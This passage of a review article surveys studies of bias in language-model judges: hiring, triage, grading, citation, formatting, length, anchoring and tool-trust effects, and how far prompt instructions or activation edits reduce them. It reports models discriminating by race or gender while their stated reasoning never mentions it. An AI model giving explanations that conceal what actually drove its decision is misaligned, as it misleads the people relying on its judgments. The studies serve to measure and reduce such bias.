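| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
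| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | not tested |

Every gap grew with the added detail. Gender gaps followed the same pattern, in favor of women, but were generally smaller. Passages in Meta's text about welcoming people from varied backgrounds could have contributed to the gaps, but the gaps in the three commercial models remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

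Some of the growth may come from lower acceptance rates. In the simple setting, most candidates got an interview regardless of their name, which left few borderline decisions that a name could change. Mistral, for example, accepted more than 80% of candidates with the simple prompt and between 30% and 53% with Meta's details. But acceptance rates cannot explain all of the growth. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of candidates both under the second instruction in the simple setting and under the third instruction with Meta's details, yet the gap was 1.4 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

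No single wording was best for both models. With Meta's details, the version of Tamkin and colleagues' warning left Mistral with a gap of 4 points, and the short legal reminder left 14. With GPT-4o, the warning left a gap of 7 points and the reminder about 1. Each figure rests on fewer than 250 pairs, so chance may account for part of these differences, but a team that chose its wording by testing one model could easily choose the wrong wording for another.

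Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision shrank the gap to 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.9 for GPT-4o. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised the gaps to 7.4, 7.8 and 4.6. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 resumes on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic details changed.

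Karvonen and Marks conclude that anti-bias prompts are fragile. Their data show that a prompt that leaves almost no gap in one setting can leave a large one in another. But every condition included an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment lacks condition B and cannot show how much of the bias the instructions removed.

The last column of the table shows their alternative, which changes the model's internal state. At each step, a model represents text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on short decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset and averaged its vectors separately for the Black and the white subjects. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that tracks race. While the model read a resume, they then moved every vector to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

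v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original vector, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. The rest of the vector stays the same. They did the same for gender.

This kept the average gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, even though they had found the directions using short invented scenarios, not resumes. The anti-bias instructions were still in the prompts, so the result reflects the instructions and the method together. But scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in the Meta setting Gemma-3 12B accepted 67% of candidates instead of 54%. The method requires access to a model's internals, so teams that rent a commercial model can't use it.

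### Judges with little bias to remove

Some models have hardly any detectable bias toward a given label even without an instruction to ignore it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was Black-sounding or white-sounding. The prompt included details of a real job posting but no anti-bias instruction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favor of Black-sounding names. For GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, the gaps by race and by gender were both under 0.2 points and not significant.

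A model like that has almost no bias for an instruction to correct. A warning that mentions only discrimination against Black applicants would be risky, because most of the newer models already slightly favor them.

A name can change many decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-sounding names by 3 points on average, but the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of those went to the Black-sounding name and 1,460 to the white-sounding one. Gao and colleagues used short candidate profiles and did not describe the employer's culture or ask the model to be selective. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that adding such details could bring a gap back.

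Sympathy is another cue that model judges may ignore without being told to. In Posner and Saran's simulated war crimes appeal, the defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. Federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o, which had not been told to ignore sympathy, was about 6 points less likely to uphold it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers shortened the trial judgment and the precedent to fit the model's input limit, but they supplied the sympathetic details in full.

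The researchers then gave GPT-4o the opposite instruction, telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, but it stopped responding to precedent, the legally relevant factor that had guided its earlier decisions. An instruction about one piece of information can evidently change the weight a model gives to another. The finding is narrow, though, because GPT-4o decided four versions of a single case 25 times each, and repeated runs of one model are not comparable to a panel of different judges.

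A defendant's identity can still affect how models judge a case. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* describes an experiment in which 20 models played jurors with backgrounds and political views assigned in the prompt. Adding the defendant's own statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. Whether the juror and the defendant had similar backgrounds mattered more, and jurors were generally harsher toward defendants unlike themselves. A team that gives its judge a persona may therefore be adding a bias that it then has to counter with instructions.

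### Names, colleges and dialect

An instruction such as "Ignore the note about who wrote each answer" refers to one piece of text, so a judge only has to find the note to identify what to discount. Identity can also be revealed by proxies, which are details such as a person's name, the college they attended or the dialect they write in. To disregard a proxy, a judge has to recognize that it reveals identity and then separate that from the other information it carries. For example, a college is a clue to a candidate's race but also a fact about their education, so an instruction to ignore race works like a limiting instruction, which allows evidence to be used for one purpose but not another.

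Indirect cues to identity, such as names, may bias model judges less than explicit labels. Claude 2.0's racial preferences were smaller when Tamkin and colleagues indicated race with a name instead of stating it. But people identified the intended race of the Black-sounding names only 58% of the time, compared with 100% for the white-sounding names, so the preferences may have been smaller because the names conveyed race less clearly.

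Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race that ordinary anonymization leaves in place. They removed names from the resumes and added membership of an alumni network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. With Meta's details and the same four anti-bias instructions, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. After the researchers edited out the race direction, which they had found without using any colleges, Mistral favored candidates from the mostly white colleges by about 1 point and Gemma by about 2. The colleges differ in more than race, but this change suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

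Models can also differ in which detail they respond to. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, using descriptions based on real hospital records, then changed each patient's gender and first name to match. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman's version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man's, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. The cause seems to differ between the two models. When only the stated gender changed, DeepSeek still rated women as less urgent (1.57 to 1), but Gemini no longer favored either gender. An instruction to ignore the patient's gender might therefore address DeepSeek's bias but miss Gemini's, which appeared only when the name changed too. Removing name, age and gender from the descriptions lowered Gemini's rate of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what repeated runs of the same prompt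 would produce.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, class and schooling. A team can delete such descriptions, but dialect is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the grading prompt told two models not to penalize "informal language or non-standard English", or errors of grammar and spelling. Both models still gave significantly lower scores to work written that way, with effects ranging from medium to very large.

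The paper calls this a failure of prompt-based debiasing and attributes it to associations too deep for a prompt to correct. But the result shows only that the instruction did not remove the whole penalty. It doesn't show how much the instruction removed or why the rest remained. An instruction to ignore the author's identity also doesn't cover an appeal to authority within the answer, such as an invented expert endorsement.

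### When the rest of the prompt leaves room

Identity tends to influence a judge more when the judge has little other information. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about students whose descriptions differed in social background. The average bias was 0.19 on the paper's scale when the descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included concrete measures of performance. This resembles the mock-jury experiment by Sue and colleagues, in which an inadmissible recording swayed jurors only when the other evidence was weak. A team may therefore reduce bias by giving the judge better evidence, with or without an instruction to ignore identity.

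More information can change the direction of a bias as well as its size. When the descriptions were vague but positive, the models blamed immigrant and working-class students more than other students for a lack of effort. When the descriptions included neutral measures of performance, the models judged the same groups more sympathetically than other students. A warning against being too harsh on immigrant students would counter the bias in the first case but increase it in the second.

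*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of missing information, though it tested for stereotyped answers rather than grading. Four open models read sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and chose which worker the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how much a model's choice of occupation changed between "he" and "she". For Llama 3 8B, the average difference was 49 percentage points when the sentence was ambiguous and 7 points when only one reading made sense.

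They also tried several debiasing prompts, and none reduced the bias consistently across models, tasks and social groups. Their main result is that a model's stereotypes before and after ordinary prompting are strongly correlated, at 0.94 or higher for gender. The correlation reflects which occupations a model associates with men or women, not the overall strength of those associations, so it would be just as high if a prompt cut every association in half. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 points when the researchers posed the task as a multiple-choice question, without any instruction about bias.

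## Telling model judges to ignore citations, formatting and length

Unlike a note about who wrote an answer, citations, headings and extra sentences are part of the answer and sometimes make it better. Telling a judge to ignore them can therefore remove a bias, but it can also stop the judge from noticing real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to measure both effects.

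### Three kinds of pair

Each TraceJudgeBench item contains a question and two answers, and the judge replies "A", "B" or "Tie". The cited answer shows things like source titles, citation markers or retrieved snippets, and the plain answer does not. Most questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial data.

| Kind of pair | How the answers differ | Right verdict |
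|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same content, but one adds a display of citations | Tie |
| One wrong | One answer reaches a wrong conclusion | The correct answer |
| Both correct, one better supported | The plain answer gives the whole chain of evidence, and the cited answer leaves out or weakens a step | The plain answer |

In the better-supported pairs, the gap between the two answers is either moderate, where the cited answer lacks a necessary step, or small, where the plain answer is only somewhat more specific.

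Two graduate students checked 400 of the pairs without knowing the expected verdicts. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 moderate-gap pairs from HotpotQA, but in only 1 of the 100 small-gap pairs. They also checked 200 less artificial pairs, in which the final answers matched and the citation display differed naturally. Both students called 183 of these equivalent. Two other annotators agreed on the better answer in 49 of 50 moderate-gap pairs from FinQA.

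Zhao and colleagues use two difference measures:

- citation effect = cited answer's win rate − plain answer's win rate
- quality effect = better answer's win rate − worse answer's win rate

The citation effect should be 0 on equivalent pairs, and the quality effect should be close to 100 points on moderate-gap pairs. A judge that always answers "tie" scores 0 on both, so it shows no citation bias on the equivalent pairs but never detects the difference in quality on the moderate-gap pairs.

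### How much citations count without an instruction

With a plain prompt, all three commercial judges often preferred the cited answer in equivalent pairs. The table shows how often it won.

| Judge | HotpotQA | FinQA | Less artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 42.3% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 44.2% | 24.6% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Claude and DeepSeek called a tie every time they compared two identical plain answers, so their preference for citations was not just random variation.

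To find out which part of the display mattered, Zhao and colleagues added one element at a time to a plain answer. In this test, GPT-5.5 chose the version with full citations 74.5% of the time and the version with only source names 58.8% of the time. It never chose the version with only the raw evidence text, and it rejected meaningless padding 99.5% of the time. Claude and DeepSeek also rejected the padding in more than 90% of comparisons, so extra length does not explain why the cited answers won. The source names seem to have made them look better supported.

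Judges almost never mentioned the identity labels that swayed them, but when the cited answer won on HotpotQA, every explanation from all three judges referred to sources or citations. GPT-5.5 also referred to them in 96.5% of its explanations for ties, so, as with identity labels, whether a judge mentions citations is a poor guide to whether they influenced its verdict.

The preference for citations can also distort a ranking of systems. Zhao and colleagues ran a small tournament that gave one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a system that gave full answers scored 67% of the available points without citations and 98% with them. With DeepSeek as the judge, the scores were 80% and 83%. DeepSeek chose the cited version in only 4 of 400 direct comparisons, although it had favored citations about half the time on the equivalent pairs. The size of the bias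 evidently depends on how the answers present their citations, as well as on the judge.

### Five strengths of instruction

Zhao and colleagues then varied the instruction in five steps:

| Level | What the prompt told the judge |
|---|---|
| L0 | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie |
| L1 | The same, but do not prefer an answer because it looks cited |
| L2 | Ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they add something the task needs |
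| L3 | Judge correctness first, then use completeness of support or specific reasoning to separate equally correct answers, but not presentation |
| L4 | Call a tie if both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one is better supported |

Strict wording removed the bias. All three commercial judges called a tie on at least 99.8% of the equivalent pairs. The plain answer won at most 0.2% of the time, so the judges did not overcorrect as some mock jurors do.

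The mildest warning, L1, may have been enough. In the small-gap pairs, the cited answer was slightly worse, but under the plain prompt it won 50.5% of the time with GPT-5.5, 24.5% with DeepSeek and 10% with Claude. Under L1, it never won with any of the three models. Zhao and colleagues do not report L1 results for the equivalent pairs, which would be the more direct test.

The drawback appeared on the moderate-gap pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

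| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The striking results in the L4 column come from a stress test that tells judges to declare ties on these pairs. GPT-5.5's result shows only that it followed this instruction most often. Gemma still picked an answer about half the time, and although it picked the better one, the prompt asked for a tie.

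The results for L2 and L3 matter more, because teams use instructions like these and neither requires a tie. L3 tells the judge to choose between correct answers by how complete their support is. Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons where one answer lacked a necessary step, and Gemma did so in 57%. The judges may have treated the missing evidence as part of the presentation they were supposed to ignore, though the experiment doesn't test this.

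At L0, the judges almost always picked the better answer on these pairs, even though the worse one had the citations. There was hardly any bias to remove, so the instruction could only do harm. It helped on pairs where the answers were equally or almost equally good. Whether a strict instruction is worth using therefore depends on how many of a team's comparisons are between answers of similar quality.

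The loss of accuracy also depends on what the worse answer lacks. In the FinQA pairs, the worse answer leaves out a step of arithmetic, such as which number to divide by. At L3, DeepSeek picked the better answer in 46% of these pairs, compared with 79% of the HotpotQA pairs. Claude did better on FinQA (94%) than on HotpotQA (71.5%).

Zhao and colleagues also tried other wordings with Claude on FinQA. Two paraphrases of L2 and one of L3 made little difference, and Claude picked the better answer 91% to 95% of the time. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties. So the most important thing to specify is whether better support can decide between two correct answers.

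Judges could still recognize plainly wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy of 93% or more on pairs with one wrong answer, although their detailed figures come from the two-step method described below, not from L4. A team that tested its instruction only on equivalent pairs and plainly wrong answers could easily conclude that the instruction had no downside.

### When a tie is a loss

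A tie is the right answer on equivalent pairs. It is reasonable on small-gap pairs, because at least one of the two annotators also called a tie on 96% of them. On moderate-gap pairs, however, a tie misses a difference that people can see.

The judges called ties on many moderate-gap pairs besides the hardest ones. At L3, Claude called ties on 42 of the 100 HotpotQA pairs and DeepSeek on 33, while the annotators called ties on 9. Each judge called ties on only 5 of those 9 pairs. If the judges had chosen pairs to tie at random, Claude would have tied about 4 of the 9 and DeepSeek about 3.

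Two answers that people grade the same may also differ in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* uses essays that people graded in whole numbers, so two essays with the same grade may differ by less than the scale can show. When the researchers left out these pairs, the rankings from all six model judges matched the human grades more closely.

Some judges call many ties even without an instruction to ignore anything. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared the relevance of search results and called a tie in about 24% to 45% of cases. Ties were more common when the choice was harder, and every model was more than 85% accurate when it did choose. To measure how many ties an instruction adds, a team should therefore count ties with and without it, as Zhao and colleagues do.

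How much a tie matters depends on how the verdict is used. In a ranking based on thousands of comparisons, extra ties may shrink the gaps between systems without changing their order. But if a program has to choose one of several answers to send to a user, a tie does not help it decide. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that scored answers one at a time and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When the researchers asked it to compare the answers directly, it almost always picked one. Its accuracy ranged from 66% on pairs with small differences in quality to 94% on pairs with large ones, so it could make distinctions that its tied scores did not show.

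Some measures of bias miss this problem. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels on summaries influence a judge, using a score that can be written as:

label influence = shift toward the favored summary / (shift toward the favored summary + shift toward the other summary + shift toward ties)

Only increases count as shifts, so if adding a label turns every verdict into a tie, the numerator is zero and the judge gets the best possible score. That makes sense for measuring whether verdicts follow the label, but anyone who chose an instruction by this score alone might pick one like L4.

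### Rewriting the answers before comparing them

Zhao and colleagues also tested a method that separates a judge's two jobs under a limiting instruction. First, a model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that links them, missing or weak support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The model leaves out source titles, citation markers and formatting. Then the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

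With this method, the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons on the moderate-gap HotpotQA pairs, and the worse answer never won. The commercial judges did about as well on FinQA. They also called a tie on all the equivalent HotpotQA pairs, so the method removed the bias without making the judges worse at telling better answers from worse ones. An earlier version that kept only information about correctness could still weaken that ability, because its records left out how well each answer supported its conclusion.

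The method uses about four times as many tokens as a single comparison and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. At GPT-5.5's prices during the experiments, that was roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons.

The high success rate may also be weak evidence about the second step. Zhao and colleagues point out that the first step already does some of the judging, because one of its fields asks for missing or weakened support. A model that fills in this field for the answer about the Black Seminoles has already found the answer's flaw, and in the second step it may only have to notice which record lists a problem. Repeating the experiment without that field would help show how much each step contributes.

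It is also unclear whether the two-step method is better than a mild warning. Averaged over the five judges, the better answer won 98.2% of the moderate-gap HotpotQA comparisons both with the two-step method and at L1, which adds only one clause to the prompt. Unlike L1, the two-step method has been tested on equivalent pairs, but it isn't perfect there either. In the direct comparisons from the tournament, DeepSeek chose the cited version 23 times out of 400 with the two-step method, and only 4 times with the plain prompt.

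Removing all signs of citations also hides bad references, which are real faults in an answer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Experts were less likely to prefer an answer when the citations in its text did not match its list of references, but the four model judges showed no comparable penalty.

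When the researchers scrambled the words in the reference titles or changed the publication years, an answer's win rate fell by 6 to 20 percentage points. But wrong years in the past lowered the win rate more than impossible years in the future, so the judges were probably not just checking whether the references were plausible. They also could not open the sources. A team that cares about references should check them separately instead of telling the judge to ignore them or trusting it to weigh them properly.

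### Formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs of answers with the same content to measure formatting bias in five models. One answer in each pair used markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The experiments date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The first column of the table shows the markdown version's win rate minus the prose version's, in percentage points, averaged over both orders of the answers. The other two columns concern length.

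| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for a padded answer | Picks a complete answer over a cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | −12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | −4 | 96% |

Markdown may make some answers easier to read, so preferring it may not be a mistake. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. This suggests that most of the models overvalued markdown, but two annotators are too few to say by how much, especially as they agreed on only about half of the pairs.

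The preference also varied by topic. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions, but showed no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists are probably more useful in a technical explanation than in a story, so an instruction to ignore formatting could remove a legitimate advantage in one setting and a bias in another.

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Two of the others only added an instruction, either to score each answer on five criteria or to reason step by step before choosing. Others ran the comparison in both orders, combined several verdicts or supplied a reference answer. The "combined budget" strategy used both instructions and ran each comparison in both orders. Soumik recommends either standardizing the formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but none of the strategies told judges to disregard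 formatting. Yin and colleagues did include formatting when they tested warnings about seven biases.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 76 to 60 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 in Claude, so most of the bias remained. The combined strategy left Gemini's preference almost unchanged and raised Claude's to 73.

Soumik also tested whether the strategies brought the judges closer to human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers. Four strategies and five judges gave 20 results, five of which were significant improvements before correction for multiple tests. The paper says in some places that three remained significant after correction and in others that two did, because it uses two statistical tests. Three remained significant in a regression that accounts for the repeated use of the same items, and two in a simpler paired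 test. The combined strategy's gains were significant in both tests for Claude, whose agreement with humans rose from 58% to 69.5%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rose from 63.5% to 71%. The gain from step-by-step reasoning with Claude was significant only in the regression.

No strategy was best for every judge, probably in part because the judges differed in how often they called ties. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but with the plain prompt four of the judges did so in only 3% or 4%. Strategies that run each comparison with the answers in both orders record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, which gives these judges more chances to match a human tie. Claude already called as many ties as people did. Step-by-step reasoning made it call fewer, but its agreement with people still rose.

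The same strategies can make a judge less accurate on a benchmark where one answer is always better. On LLMBar, which pairs good answers with superficially attractive bad ones, the combined strategy lowered Llama's agreement with the correct verdicts from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%. A team should therefore choose a strategy by testing it with its own judge, on comparisons similar to the ones that judge will make.

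### Why "ignore length" misfires

A longer answer may contain more padding or more information, and Soumik tested both cases. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer without adding new facts. In another 25 pairs, a program had cut a good answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

In the table above, Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the cut one. An instruction to ignore length could help Llama with the padded pairs, but if Llama followed it by discounting longer answers in general, it would do worse on the pairs where one answer was cut. Claude has no preference for padding to correct, so the instruction offers it little benefit and carries the same risk.

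To ignore length properly, a judge would have to decide how good each answer would be if both said the same things in the same number of words. This is difficult because length and content are usually correlated. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

Hou and colleagues had four judges compare 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with and without the line "Do NOT allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Without that line, three of the judges favored longer answers, even after the researchers accounted for differences in content. An answer's chance of winning rose by 9 to 11 percentage points for each standard deviation by which it was longer than the other. The fourth judge, a model trained specifically to compare answers, had no such preference,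 and the experts who judged the same pairs had no clear preference for longer answers either.

Adding the line left 97% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the judge. Even if every changed verdict had gone to the shorter answer, its win rate would have risen by only about 3 percentage points. Hou and colleagues did not measure the length effect again with the line in place, but most of it probably remained.

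In their other set of comparisons, which has 169 pairs, the experts themselves favored longer answers by 21 points per standard deviation, while the three judges that preferred length did so by 6 to 11 points. An instruction that made these judges ignore length entirely could therefore have moved them further from the experts. However, the set is small and compares only two systems, so the longer answers may have come from the better system.

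A limiting instruction could tell the judge to give no credit for repetition or padding but to count added information that helps answer the question. None of these studies tested that wording on length, and the ties at L3 suggest that a judge may discount useful detail even when the prompt allows the judge to count it.

Another option is to make the answers equally long before the judge sees them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries to within 10% of a target length, the figure fell to about 57%. Rewriting also changed the summaries' content, so length may not explain the whole drop. The method took some effort because 40% to 93% of first drafts, depending on the model, missed the target.

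## Telling model judges to ignore answer order, earlier scores and majority opinion

Of the information in a model judge's prompt, an earlier verdict is most like a confession that a court has excluded. It bears directly on the decision, it is often informative, and the team could have left it out. The team can't leave out answer order, because two answers have to appear in some order.

### Earlier scores

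People's estimates tend to shift toward any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, recounted by Kapetanovic and colleagues, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

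Their own experiment tested eight model judges by adding a random failing score and revision details to the prompt. The table shows how the results changed when the prompt included these details.

| Judge | Average score | Share that passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
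| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in scores was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though barely for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. Scores fell by an average of 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

The researchers then told the judge to use only the rubric and to disregard "any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata". They explained that these details are for tracking and ended the instruction with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." In the four-condition test with GPT-4.1, which used a single summary, the average bias was about as large with this instruction (0.46 points) as without it (0.43).

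The instruction changed how GPT-4.1 responded to the size of the earlier score, which the average doesn't show. Without the instruction, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points, but with it, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered. If the fitted lines are accurate, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.8 points without the instruction, while an earlier score of 3.9 hardly lowered it. With the instruction, both lowered it by about 0.46 points. The instruction therefore reduced the bias when the earlier score was very low and increased it when the earlier score was just below the pass mark.

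The remaining bias may come from the information that the text had already failed once, rather than from the exact earlier score. In a separate test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without extra details, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and an earlier score. The probability that the new score would start with a 4 instead of a 5 was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. All the earlier scores were failing ones, so the study can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new score.

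Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the bias worse. On the summary, the drop grew to 0.63 points, and the new score followed the earlier one more closely.

The disregard instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 classified companies' messages, where it reduced the estimated loss of accuracy from a wrong earlier label to zero. An older classifier had labeled those messages correctly. The researchers also used 222 messages that it had labeled wrongly, to see how often GPT-4.1 would correct the mistake:

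| Prompt | Corrected without seeing the wrong label | Corrected after seeing it | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 21.6% | 11.3% | 10.4 |
| Disregard instruction | 29.7% | 22.5% | 7.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 14.4 |

On these messages the instruction removed only about 30% of the loss, perhaps because a judge finds it harder to ignore a wrong label that it was likely to choose anyway. The wrong labels were a real classifier's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on 66% of the messages without having seen the label. In the other group, the researchers had picked the wrong labels at random, and GPT-4.1 chose the same label on its own only 11% of the time.

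Studies of numerical estimation also have mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite Lou and Sun, who found that telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore an anchor did not fully remove its effect. They also cite Sumita and colleagues, who tested six cognitive biases and found that making a model aware of a bias effectively reduced it. Wistrich and colleagues found that human judges also have trouble ignoring anchors, in this case settlement demands.

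### False assurances from a tool

A random score contains no useful information, but other programs' findings are often worth using. When they are, a team wants its judge to check them instead of ignoring them.

Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool*, using models that audit code for security flaws. Each piece of code came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which developers had fixed it. The models also saw notes from a static analyzer, a tool that inspects code without running it. Some notes were false. A false assurance reported a safety check that the flawed version lacked, and a false alarm reported that the fixed version lacked a check. A model could refute either kind by reading the code.

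The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any model. They made deepseek-chat more accurate on the fixed code (79%, compared with 67% with true notes), apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. It therefore missed false assurances mainly because it didn't verify them, even though it usually could.

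The 11-point drop may overstate the harm of the assurances themselves, because the model also lost a useful hint when false reassurances replaced the true notes about the missing check. Deleting all the assurances, including the false ones, did not restore detection, which fits this explanation.

Liu and Gao tried two changes to the wording of the prompt. Telling the model to treat every note as unverified, and to quote the relevant code before relying on one, raised detection by 11 points, which was not significant. Relabeling each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82%, which was highly significant. On new code, the relabeling raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Liu and Gao had chosen the relabeling as the best of four strategies using the same 83 functions on which they measured its effect, and they think this exaggerated the first result.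 A team that tries several wordings and keeps the best one can overestimate its effect in the same way, so it should retest that wording on new items.

Checking the notes in a separate call was more reliable. When deepseek-chat was then shown which claims the code contradicted, its detection rate rose from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs, with no loss when the notes were true. The rate for Alibaba's qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

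### Giving the judge a reason for doubt

A warning in the prompt worked better in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026). Judges checked whether the internet standard cited in an answer was still in force. The prompt included the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and a newer one, and in some conditions a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. For 24 standards, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly showed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

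| Judge | Without the record | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The researchers then added a warning that the record was incomplete and might list a replaced standard as still in force. The warning restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although the improvement for Claude was not significant. Describing the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger had a similar effect. Gemma regained at most 5 of its 13 lost catches with either wording.

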